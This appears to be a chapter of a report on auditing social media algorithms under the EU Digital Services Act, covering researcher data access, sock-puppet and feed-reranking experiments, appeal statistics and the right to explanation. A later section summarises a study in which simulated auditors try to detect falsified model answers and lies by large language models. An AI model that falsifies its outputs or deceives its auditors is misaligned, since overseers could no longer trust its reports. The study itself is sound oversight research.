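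Platforms decide which researchers can access their public data, and their approval rates differ widely. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026). Bruns noted down these figures, which come from the Weizenbaum Institute's tracking project, at a talk. Some of the rejections rest on grounds the DSA doesn't allow. The Commission has fined X partly over researchers' access, and X now has until January 2027 to carry out a plan the Commission accepted in July, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

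Successful applicants usually get access through a research API, which lets their programs request data. Bekavac and Mayer, who also audited X's code, measured how much these APIs leave out in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). They ran two automated test accounts, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts as the accounts received them, then later searched for the same posts through the research APIs and found about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts.

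The Instagram figure is out of date. When it was measured, Meta, which owns Instagram, gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta cut the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current threshold would exclude only 2.5 percent of posts in the same sample.

The missing quarter of TikTok posts seems to have a different cause. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the posts on TikTok itself in early March 2025, 23 percent had already gone, because users had deleted or hidden them or TikTok had removed them. TikTok also withholds posts by users under 18, but these made up less than 1 percent. The researchers don't break down the loss by cause, but the API seems to have returned nearly all the posts that were still online.

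This loss affected political posts more than others. Only 54 percent of them were still up, compared with 79 percent of the rest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts in people's feeds make false claims about an election, and that the platform removes 80 of them after a week. A researcher who then requests the data finds 20 false posts among 920, or about 2 percent, although 10 percent of the posts in people's feeds were false. The longer the platform took to remove the 80 posts, the more people would have seen them, but her data wouldn't show this. Collecting data early only partly solves the problem, because TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has disappeared.

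The percentages come from only two test accounts, both of which followed politics closely, so they won't hold for every feed, though the mechanism should hold for most.

### Applying for internal data

Suppose a researcher at the University of Malta wants to know whether TikTok's software wrongly removes Maltese videos more often than English ones. Public data can't help her because it doesn't include the removed videos. She needs a sample of them with the score the software gave each one, which she has been able to request since October 2025.

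Her application has to show that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk in the EU, and she must publish her results free of charge, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator makes the final decision on most applications because most of the big platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. She can apply to it directly or through the Maltese regulator, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on. If she also wants to study Instagram, she needs a second application.

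If the Irish regulator approves, it grants her vetted researcher status and sends TikTok a "reasoned request" on her behalf. TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can ask only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative. The regulator can end her access if she stops meeting the conditions, as a legal guide on Mondaq explains.

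Her hardest task may be specifying the data she wants, because she doesn't know whether TikTok stores the scores, for how long or under what name. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes this as a standoff, since platforms expect specific requests from people who can't know what exists. Platforms are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of their data. Under the delegated act that set up the process, available on EUR-Lex, the catalogues need not be exhaustive and should not limit what researchers ask for. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS considers the catalogues superficial so far, according to a summary of her September 2026 talk in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

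By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). The next day, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the process began, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any applications.

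Some delay was likely, because the procedure is new, it involves several regulators and a good deal of privacy law, and regulators go through several rounds of questions with each applicant. But 49 applications is not a large number. Platforms aren't responsible for delays at this stage either, because they can object only after a regulator has approved the request.

### The platforms' objections

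While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't remove the concern about researchers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began when a Cambridge University psychologist collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app and passed the data to a political consultancy.

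Today's process would make that harder. He would have had to declare his commercial interests, carry out a data protection assessment and meet recognised security standards, and a regulator could have ended his access. The regulator can also require researchers to analyse the data on a secure system that lets only results out. But a small university may not be able to afford the security that a large one already has.

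The privacy objection is strong for private messages but weak for the results of the experiments that platforms constantly run on their own designs. Researchers have asked for these results too. A table showing that a new feed raised viewing time by 4 percent and reports of harassment by 9 percent needn't identify anyone.

Trade secrecy and security are stronger reasons to withhold data from the public than from a vetted researcher, who has to keep it confidential. The Maltese project, for example, could report error rates without revealing the score at which TikTok removes a video.

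### Seeing a system without controlling it

*Seeing without knowing*, an article by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, suggests that these records would not do much on their own. It sets out ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. One is that disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power to act on it. Another is that a company can hide what matters in a mass of material, and a third is that people can see the parts of a system without understanding how it behaves.

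The EU database supports all three points. It holds billions of records, and most readers can't use them to judge an individual decision. Researchers pointed out the oddities in X's statements early on, but X was still filing the same kind of statement in late 2025.

Other cases fit Ananny and Crawford's argument less well. When US regulators and rival airlines could read Sabre's ranking criteria, the regulators rewrote the rules. Meta lowered its follower threshold to 100 in November 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission had provisionally found that it was giving researchers too little access. Meta may have planned the change anyway, but researchers had documented the gap and the Commission, which can impose fines, had taken it up. Ananny and Crawford's argument doesn't rule out such outcomes, since in both cases a regulator had power as well as information. Their argument is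 a good reason not to accept disclosure as a substitute for enforcement, but it offers only weak support for disclosing less, because regulators can hardly object to a threshold that nobody knows about.

*Transparent to whom* adds that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. Rival airlines were such an audience because they lost money on every biased screen. The audience for the database of statements is a handful of university groups, who publish their findings months after the decisions.

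Some of that work can be done outside universities. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that a program check every transparency report against the template before publication. Such a check could have flagged the table in which X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

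## Testing a system from outside

Platforms write their own transparency reports, and regulators have been slow to open internal data to researchers. Outside testing requires neither the reports nor the data, and there are four main ways to do it.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Whether changing one detail changes the decision | Misses bias that enters through other details |
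| Scripted test accounts | How the system responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | The accounts don't behave like people and often break the platform's terms |
| Donated data | What real users saw | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Re-ordering a live feed | How a different ranking affects people | Most volunteers drop out, and the ranking is the researchers' own |

A platform can also change its software halfway through a test without telling anyone, which can ruin a comparison between one week and the next. Testers reduce this risk by simultaneously running the test versions they want to compare.

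### Changing one detail

A paired test uses two inputs that are identical except for one detail. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on identical CVs, to suggest different ethnic groups and genders, and had software rank the CVs against a job description. If a tester compared 500 such pairs and the software ignored names, each group of names should rank higher about 250 times, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 22. A count of 290 would be strong evidence that names affect the ranking, because nothing else differs within a pair.

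A paired test that finds no difference proves much less than one that does. Changing the race on a patient's record would not have changed the score from the US health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because race was not an input and the bias came in through past spending. Paired tests also work only where testers can submit invented inputs. They can do this with CVs, but filing invented welfare claims would be fraud.

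*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for advertising. An auditor buys two ads, aims both at the same audience at the same time, and compares who sees them. If one job ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the auditor's targeting can't be the reason.

### Accounts run by software

A scripted test account, or "sock puppet", is a user account run by a program that searches, watches and scrolls according to instructions and records what the platform recommends. A tester can make two such accounts differ in only one way, which is impossible with two real people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) adds that test accounts reveal an algorithm's starting point, before a real user's activity obscures it.

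Small details of the set-up matter. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts on computers inside the country, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. It used each account only once, so that videos watched in one run could not affect the next.

The main weakness is that scripts imitate people badly. A program might watch every fitness video to the end and skip everything else, which almost no teenager would do. Some researchers now let language models run the accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test users with characters drawn from survey data, and argues that the model's biases cancel out when the tester compares two runs of the same character. That is true if the biases add the same amount to both runs. But if the model clicks on politics twice as often as a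 person would, both runs show the feed of an unusually political user, and the difference between them may not apply to anyone else.

Test accounts can also get researchers into legal trouble, because they may breach the platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits such accounts for research on systemic risks. This is a generous reading, since the article gives researchers access to public data and doesn't mention fake accounts. In the United States, Christian Sandvig, the lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, went to court over whether such research breaks the federal anti-hacking law. A judge held in 2020 that breaching a website's terms is not by itself a crime under that law. A platform can still close the accounts or sue. Data donation carries a similar risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University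 who were collecting political ads from volunteers' feeds.

### TikTok's ads to minors

The DSA bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. But it counts something as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer instead, the ban doesn't apply to the influencer's video. Solarova and colleagues tested how much this gap matters on TikTok.

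A test in December 2025 used pairs of accounts. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, location in Germany and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). Each account spent a day searching for its topic and watching, liking and bookmarking matching videos. For the next ten days, it scrolled through the For You feed for an hour a day, at the same time as its partner. A language model was used to check each video's description against the account's interest, and the account engaged with videos that matched and skipped the rest.

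A second model examined three frames of every video to identify ads. It sorted them into formal ads (which TikTok is paid to show), videos that creators had labelled as commercial, and commercial videos without a label. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and each agreed with the model on about nine in ten. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because the model had trouble with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics.

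The six remaining accounts saw 7,095 videos, including 1,346 ads of all kinds. The researchers calculated what share of each account's ads matched its interest, then subtracted the share of ads on the same topic among those shown to the other accounts of the same age group. They call the difference the profiling effect. The table gives it in percentage points:

| Account | Formal ads matching its interest | Profiling effect | Other ads matching its interest | Profiling effect |
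|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | −24 | 136 of 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | +16 | 154 of 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 of 0 | none measurable | 40 of 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | +10 | 214 of 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | +33 | 41 of 44 | +93 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | +14 | 82 of 93 | +87 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiling minors for formal ads, but that other commercial videos reach minors through strong profiling. The evidence for compliance is thin. The three minors saw only 28 formal ads in total, of which four (14 percent) matched the account's interest. That sample is too small to distinguish their rate from the adults' 21 percent. The gaming minor's result even suggests profiling and is statistically significant, but it is based on only seven ads, too few to be reliable.

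The audit gives better evidence that TikTok shows minors fewer formal ads. Formal ads made up 28 of the 2,395 videos shown to minors and 515 of the 4,700 shown to adults. But this difference came from the fitness and gaming pairs; in the beauty pair, the minor saw 21 formal ads and the adult saw six.

The effects for the other ads are far too large for classification errors to explain. However, these accounts had liked and bookmarked every video they saw on their topic. A feed that responds with more makeup videos will naturally include some that a brand paid for. To find out whether TikTok tailors commercial videos more closely than ordinary ones, a tester would have to compare the share of commercial videos that matched the account's topic with the share of ordinary videos that did.

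The claim that profiling of minors is "5-8 times stronger" also needs care, because it compares unlabelled and creator-labelled ads shown to minors with formal ads shown to adults. For the same kinds of ads, the effects were nearly as large for adults as for minors. The legal gap remains despite these caveats, because TikTok still uses what it has learned about a 16-year-old to choose commercial videos for her, whether or not its software identifies them as commercial.

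### How many observations a test needs

Suppose that 10 percent of the videos an adult sees on a platform promote gambling, and a tester wants to be able to tell if the share for minors is 12 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of video views, or impressions, she needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. She needs about 3,800 videos per group, which a test account can scroll through in a couple of weeks.

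Unfortunately, the formula assumes that the impressions are independent, and videos in the same feed are not. An account that lingers on one poker video will get more of them. Statisticians measure this with a within-account correlation, ρ, which is 0 if videos in one account's feed are no more alike than videos from different accounts' feeds, and 1 if they are all the same in the respect that matters. With m impressions per account, the tester has to multiply the sample by

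1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 impressions per account and a correlation of 0.1 between impressions from the same account, the required sample grows by a factor of 5.9. She needs about 22,600 impressions in each group, from about 450 accounts. Recording more impressions per account hardly helps. With 500 from each, she would still need about 390 accounts per group, and no number of impressions would bring this below about 380.

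Solarova and colleagues had only one account for each combination of age and interest, and their significance tests treated every ad as independent. If ads shown to the same account had a correlation of 0.1, the 301 formal ads shown to the adult account interested in fitness would contain about as much information as ten independent ads. The 10-point profiling effect for that account would then have a margin of error of about 30 points. With the same correction, the effects of 84 to 93 points for minors' other ads would still be well above the margin of error.

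Running several identical accounts would be an easy improvement. If the feeds of two identical accounts set to age 16 differ as much as the feeds of accounts set to 16 and 20, the tester can't attribute the second difference to age.

### Data from real users

Test accounts show what a platform would recommend to a certain kind of user, but there may be few such users. To learn what people actually see, researchers ask volunteers to donate data, as the Uber drivers did with their trip records. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 784 people ran a browser extension at the start of a 2023 study. The extension saved the first 100 posts from X's algorithmic feed and the first 100 from the feed that showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers collected another 599 captures at the end of the study.

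News organisations wrote 26.7 percent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3 percent of those in the algorithmic feeds. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feeds, at 27.3 percent compared with 21.5 percent, and so was the share of conservative-leaning posts, at 17.1 percent compared with 14.6 percent. Each volunteer supplied both feeds, so differences in taste between volunteers can't explain these gaps.

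The volunteers may still be unusual. The extension required Chrome on a desktop computer, and only about 13 percent of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran it, even though the researchers paid extra for doing so. People who are careful about privacy, or who use X only on their phones, might have quite different feeds.

### The algorithm or the user

A test supports a causal claim about an algorithm if the algorithm is the only thing that differs. Researchers can meet this condition by ranking the posts available to one person at a given moment in two ways, or by randomly assigning people to feeds. Comparing feeds donated by young men and older women would not be enough, because the two groups follow different accounts and watch different videos, so the difference between their feeds would mix the algorithm's effect with their own choices.

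An outside observer can easily blame an algorithm for an effect it didn't cause. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* cites a 2024 audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, in which some test accounts built their networks from the suggestions and others ignored them. The accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks, so a researcher who blamed the suggestions for surrounding users with like-minded people would have had it backwards, at least for these accounts.

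But the algorithm can also influence users' choices. In their main experiment, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off for existing users of the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect.

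The researchers think people found new accounts to follow through the algorithm, especially those of conservative activists, and kept following them. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. An auditor who compared such a user's algorithmic and chronological feeds would attribute these posts to the user's own choices. The comparison would correctly measure what the algorithm adds now but miss its earlier effect on whom the user followed.

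Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Only 24 percent of participants had been using that feed, which they had to select themselves. The results held after adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics, but the researchers could not adjust for personality.

### Re-ordering a live feed

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested feeds that X does not offer, without the company's cooperation, in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025).

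Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains that the ranking used a language model to check every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as likely to polarise if it expressed at least four of them.

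Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group, and no feeds changed for the first three days. In one, with 727 people, the extension then moved these posts far down the treatment group's feeds for a week, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of these posts to the treatment group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent. The added posts came from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts.

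The next day, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarising posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More polarising posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three or more years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Reassuringly, the two experiments moved people in opposite directions. Oddly, though, a 23 percent increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91 percent cut. The estimates are probably too imprecise to show how the effect depends on the amount of exposure.

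Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer of these posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The changes had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience, so it is unlikely that many guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers.

The sample was far from typical. All participants identified as Democrats (two thirds) or Republicans, used X in a desktop browser, and had feeds with at least 5 percent political posts. About 5,600 people started the screening and 1,256 finished the study. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

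Random assignment here supports a causal claim about polarising posts, but it doesn't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile than another ranking would. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with the chronological feed and found no significant effect on this kind of polarisation.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, larger and much longer experiment. Over six months around the same election, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 volunteers to the usual rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, while another added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

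Across all five, an index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32, which suggests that a less divisive feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and posts that challenged political stereotypes.

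Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. Even if the new rankings did nothing, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. The polarisation result is barely significant at the 5 percent level, so it is modest evidence on its own. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

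Dropout was severe. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and answered at least one survey. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last. People left at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but those who stay for months may not react like those who leave. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and this probably made the measured effect smaller. An experiment on a few thousand users also can't show how politicians and journalists would change their posts if a platform switched everyone to a new ranking.

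### What users notice

Researchers decide in advance what these tests will measure, so the tests can miss harms that nobody thought to look for. Participatory auditing tries to find such harms by asking users to examine the system themselves. Rezk and colleagues held three workshops at the University of Glasgow with 21 people, who used a custom search engine for Wikipedia articles. They compared a simple keyword ranking with a neural model that takes account of meaning.

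For the query "famous doctor", the neural model scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure that rewards putting relevant results near the top, while the keyword ranking scored 0.09. Participants also preferred the neural results, but some noticed that the doctors were mostly dead men and many were European. The relevance score could not have revealed this, because it counts any famous doctor as relevant, regardless of gender, origin or whether they are alive.

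The participants were much worse at detecting manipulation. For the query "Tylenol", a painkiller brand, the researchers had altered an irrelevant biography to raise it from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the results at first, and questioned the biography only after the facilitators repeatedly asked them to look closely. They had come to trust the model during the earlier tasks, much as professional reviewers become less careful when software is reliable.

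The workshops had twenty-one participants, many of them students, and the researchers chose the queries, so the results can't show how common either reaction is. The workshops are more useful for finding things to test. For example, someone could then run a few hundred searches for professions and count how many return mostly men.

### What more access would add

Outside testers often ask for access to a system's internals, and companies often refuse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much such access helps with different tasks. They simulated auditors with small neural networks and varied each auditor's query limit, computing capacity and access to the model's internals.

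In the first task, which used 1,650 small models that the researchers had trained, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. More computing capacity cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an outside tester can already see and mostly needs more of.

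In the second task, the auditor had to detect falsified answers, where a company reported its model's answer to a different query instead of the real one. The score was the chance that the auditor would find a falsified answer more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. With only the model's final answers, the auditor scored about 0.50, however many queries it made and however much computing capacity it had. Seeing the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing the model's internal layers added about 0.11 more, which brought the average to only about 0.69.

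Access also helped in a third task, detecting lies by large language models, but mainly with the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on other kinds.

The models in the first two tasks had five inputs and used synthetic data, so the exact figures won't carry over to TikTok or a bank, but the reason the two tasks differed should. A tester who wants to know whether a system treats two groups differently can usually learn more from another thousand test cases than from looking inside the system. But even with a million test cases, she can't confirm that the public gets the same system she tested. Goyal and colleagues gave their auditors plausible but falsified answers, and the auditors couldn't have detected the falsification from the answers alone.

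An operator could treat a tester differently from the public deliberately, or by accident because large platforms constantly try out different versions of their software on different users. Donated data reduce the problem because they come from real accounts. If test accounts and donors with similar habits see very different feeds, something is wrong with the test or with the platform. Finding out which requires comparing the test with the operator's records of what it showed to whom, and that takes the powers of a regulator or an auditor working inside the company.

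## Giving people reasons, appeals and a choice of ranking

An outside test can show that a bank's software treats two groups differently, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused. In the EU, she can ask the bank for an explanation. The leading ruling on what a company must tell applicants came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### The right to an explanation

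An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it showed her a score that implied very good credit. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

CK won in court in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided the agency had already told her enough, so she went to court again. The second court's expert thought she needed the data that went into her score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, and the value she got for each factor. He also wanted her to have a year of scores from the same formula so she could check the agency's account.

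In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. It held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula alone doesn't meet this standard, nor does a description of every step. The agency can't avoid this by saying its model is too complicated to explain. If the score behind the refusal differed from the one it showed CK, it has to explain that too. The court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them. The right covers the same decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR, so it doesn't normally extend to a post's place in a feed.

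A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with EU law.

This is a sensible compromise, but the regulator needs someone who can read a scoring model, and the applicant has to trust that person's judgement. It can also be slow. The ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

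### What would have changed the answer

The court suggested that a company could tell the person how different her data would have had to be to produce another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 110 on this formula:

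score = monthly income / 20 − debt / 100 + 10 × years at current address

An applicant earns €2,400 a month, owes €3,000 and moved into her flat a year ago. Her score is 120 − 30 + 10 = 100, so the bank refuses her. She would have reached the required 110 if she had earned €200 more a month, owed €1,000 less, or lived in the flat for another year.

The smallest of these changes depends on how one compares euros with years. Repaying €1,000 is probably the easiest if she has savings, but the bank may not know whether she has savings, so it should give her several options. It should also warn her that one change can undo another. If she takes a job in another city that pays €200 more, she gains 10 points for income but loses 10 for her new address.

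A more serious problem is that the explanation doesn't show whether the threshold is justified. Suppose the bank requires 110 points in the north of the city and only 95 in the south, although northerners with the same score repay just as often. The bank can truthfully tell a northern applicant that she would have got the loan with €1,000 less debt, but she won't learn that someone in the south with identical finances got the loan.

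The counterfactual "if you had lived in the south" would expose this, but a bank that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose is unlikely to disclose that one. A regulator could require a counterfactual for every piece of personal data that affected the decision, including data the applicant can't change, such as her date of birth.

Even a full set of explanations would not reveal some biases. Suppose the threshold is the same everywhere, but frequent movers repay as reliably as people who stay put. The formula penalises movers for no good reason, yet "stay another year" sounds like helpful advice. Only the repayment records of many borrowers would reveal the mistake. Similarly, a Black patient assessed by the US health-care algorithm could have been told, accurately, that she would have qualified if her past care had cost more.

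### From notice to outside appeal

The DSA sets out a longer route for disputes over content and accounts. It can begin when someone submits a notice reporting a post. The platform must decide what to do and tell that person its decision. If it restricts the post, it must also send the poster a statement of reasons.

Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, about a decision that goes against them, and the platform may not rely on software alone to answer. They can then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body, which is usually free for them because the platform pays. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decisions. Users can also go to court at any stage.

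Internal complaints succeed fairly often. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025:

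| Service | Complaints (millions) | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 | 11.8% |

Across all the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, 39.1 percent of complaints succeeded. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report how many succeeded. If none did, the overall rate would fall to 28 percent.

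### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok's 46 percent rate covers only decisions that users challenged, so it doesn't measure how often TikTok gets decisions wrong overall. Users challenge few decisions. The EU database showed 10.7 billion restrictions for one six-month period in early 2025. Even if the other three half-years added only 2 billion each, users appealed less than 1 percent of the total.

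Shopping listings make up most of that total, and people appeal much more often on social media. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints, equal to about 6 percent of the restrictions it reported imposing on its own initiative in the same half-year. The equivalent figure for Instagram was about 16 percent. These percentages are slightly too high, because some complaints concern other decisions, such as a refusal to remove a reported post.

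People who appeal are a self-selected sample. Those who know they broke the rules may not appeal, which raises the reversal rate. Appeal statistics also miss wrongful removals that go unchallenged, since someone whose harmless joke was taken down may not bother to appeal.

Unfounded complaints lower a platform's reversal rate. In the same six months, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". If each suspension followed three such complaints, YouTube reversed its decision in about 27 percent of the remaining cases, nearly three times its published rate. Marketplaces may have high reversal rates because a seller can get a correctly removed listing back by adding a missing safety document.

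TikTok may still judge the accuracy of its automated decisions by how many it reverses on appeal. It claims that 97.6 percent of these decisions were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4 percent. That is close to the share of reported restrictions it reversed on appeal, which was 2.8 percent, or about 7.1 million decisions. The two percentages don't cover quite the same decisions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

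Reversals still give an overseer a minimum count of the mistakes the platform has recognised, and a sudden rise in reversals for one rule or language is a good reason to investigate.

### What the outside bodies find

Very few disputes go beyond the platforms' internal complaint systems. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies that handle these disputes ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the cases they decided. Six months earlier, the Commission had counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms' decisions were overturned in 52 percent of closed cases.

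Platforms did not necessarily get worse at moderation in between. Much of the difference probably comes from cases that nobody could review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest settlement bodies, which made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |
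| For the user after review | 1,714 |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 |

Users won 88 percent of all these cases but only 59 percent of those that the centre could review. Most of the wins by default were in disputes over suspended accounts, which the centre began to accept in June 2025. In those cases, nobody independent examined why the user had lost the account. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions. When the centre did review suspensions, across all platforms, it sided with the user only about a third of the time.

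The 59 percent isn't an error rate either. About two thirds of the reviewed disputes over posts that platforms had left up concerned hate speech, and many of these came from campaign groups that had searched for rule-breaking posts. The centre agreed with users in 70 percent of the hate-speech disputes and just under half of the others.

Winning a dispute often changes nothing. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from another body, the Berlin-based User Rights. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights thought it should in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta did so in about 13 percent. Users got what they asked for in 69 percent of TikTok cases and below 7 percent of Meta cases.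 Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in presenting the system as worthwhile, but that interest does not easily explain the gap between two companies under the same law.

Funding is a weakness of the system. RTÉ reports that the Appeals Centre started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and now charges social media companies a fee for each case. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that often sides with users could attract more cases and earn more. Regulators could test for this bias by giving the same hundred disputes to several bodies and comparing their decisions.

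### Individual justice and faulty systems

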